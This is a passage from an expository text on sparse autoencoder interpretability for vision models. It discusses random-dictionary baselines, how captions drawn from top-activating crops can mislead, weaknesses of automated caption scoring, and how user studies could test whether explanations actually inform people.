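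There is less evidence for images. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP, but only by looking at example pictures. Some trained atoms in two of the four layers showed clearer concepts, while many in the other two were ambiguous. Klotz and colleagues used a numerical baseline, and their trained SAEs matched human labels considerably better than an untrained one. This is encouraging, but an entirely untrained SAE is easier to beat than one with random atoms and a trained encoder. Colour dominated CRAFT's atoms for a network with random weights. Like single words in text, it may be a simple property of the input that survives without any learning.

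### What a caption can hide

People usually name an atom after looking at the crops that activate it most. Suppose an atom is active on 1,000 crops, and the ten strongest all show heels, but only 200 of the 1,000 do. The name "heel" fits those ten crops but is wrong for 80% of the crops where the atom might appear in an explanation. The atom has a moderate coefficient on most of those crops, and the person who chose the name never saw them.

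Peng and colleagues found an atom in a text model that was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. Someone who saw only a few of the mathematical examples would have chosen a name that fit them but not the films. In a larger dictionary, these meanings had separate atoms.

A caption can also be too broad and still score well on an automated test. In the test that Korznikov and colleagues used, one language model writes a description from up to 15 of the strongest examples. Another then uses the description to predict whether the atom is active on 100 further examples, 50 that activate it and 50 random ones that do not. If the same test were run on an image atom that responds only to dalmatians but has the caption "dog", all 50 active crops would show dogs, and perhaps two of the 50 inactive ones would too. Predictions based on the caption would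 be correct for 98 of the 100 crops, even though the caption is wrong about every other breed.

Showing crops from the whole range of coefficients would reveal the first kind of mistake. The test needs near misses, such as other dogs on which the atom is inactive, to reveal the second. Neither check shows whether the network uses the atom, which Shi and colleagues stress in their survey is a separate question.

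Two people may also read the same crops differently. A crop of a rabbit's head contains fur, and a crop of its body contains an outline and a texture, so the crops alone cannot show whether the "head" and "fur" atoms that Bhusal and colleagues compared are named correctly. Participants in the study of ACE found it much easier to spot the odd picture out than to agree on a word for the rest.

A user study should therefore ask people to make predictions from the captions. They could predict whether an atom will be active on a new picture, including pictures with moderate coefficients and near misses, and how the classifier's answer will change when someone edits the named part. CRAFT's study came closest by asking people to predict the classifier's answers to new photographs, but it had no group that saw explanations from a random dictionary. Such a group would show how much of the benefit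 came from the right atoms and how much from looking at more examples.

Including explanations known to be wrong would be just as useful. If participants trust a caption about boots equally whether the network relied on the boots or the background, the explanation has made them more confident but not better informed.

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the atoms as a source of hypotheses to test. On that view, the caption "ski pants" for the astronaut's trousers was useful even if it was wrong, because it suggested an edit to the photograph that could test it.
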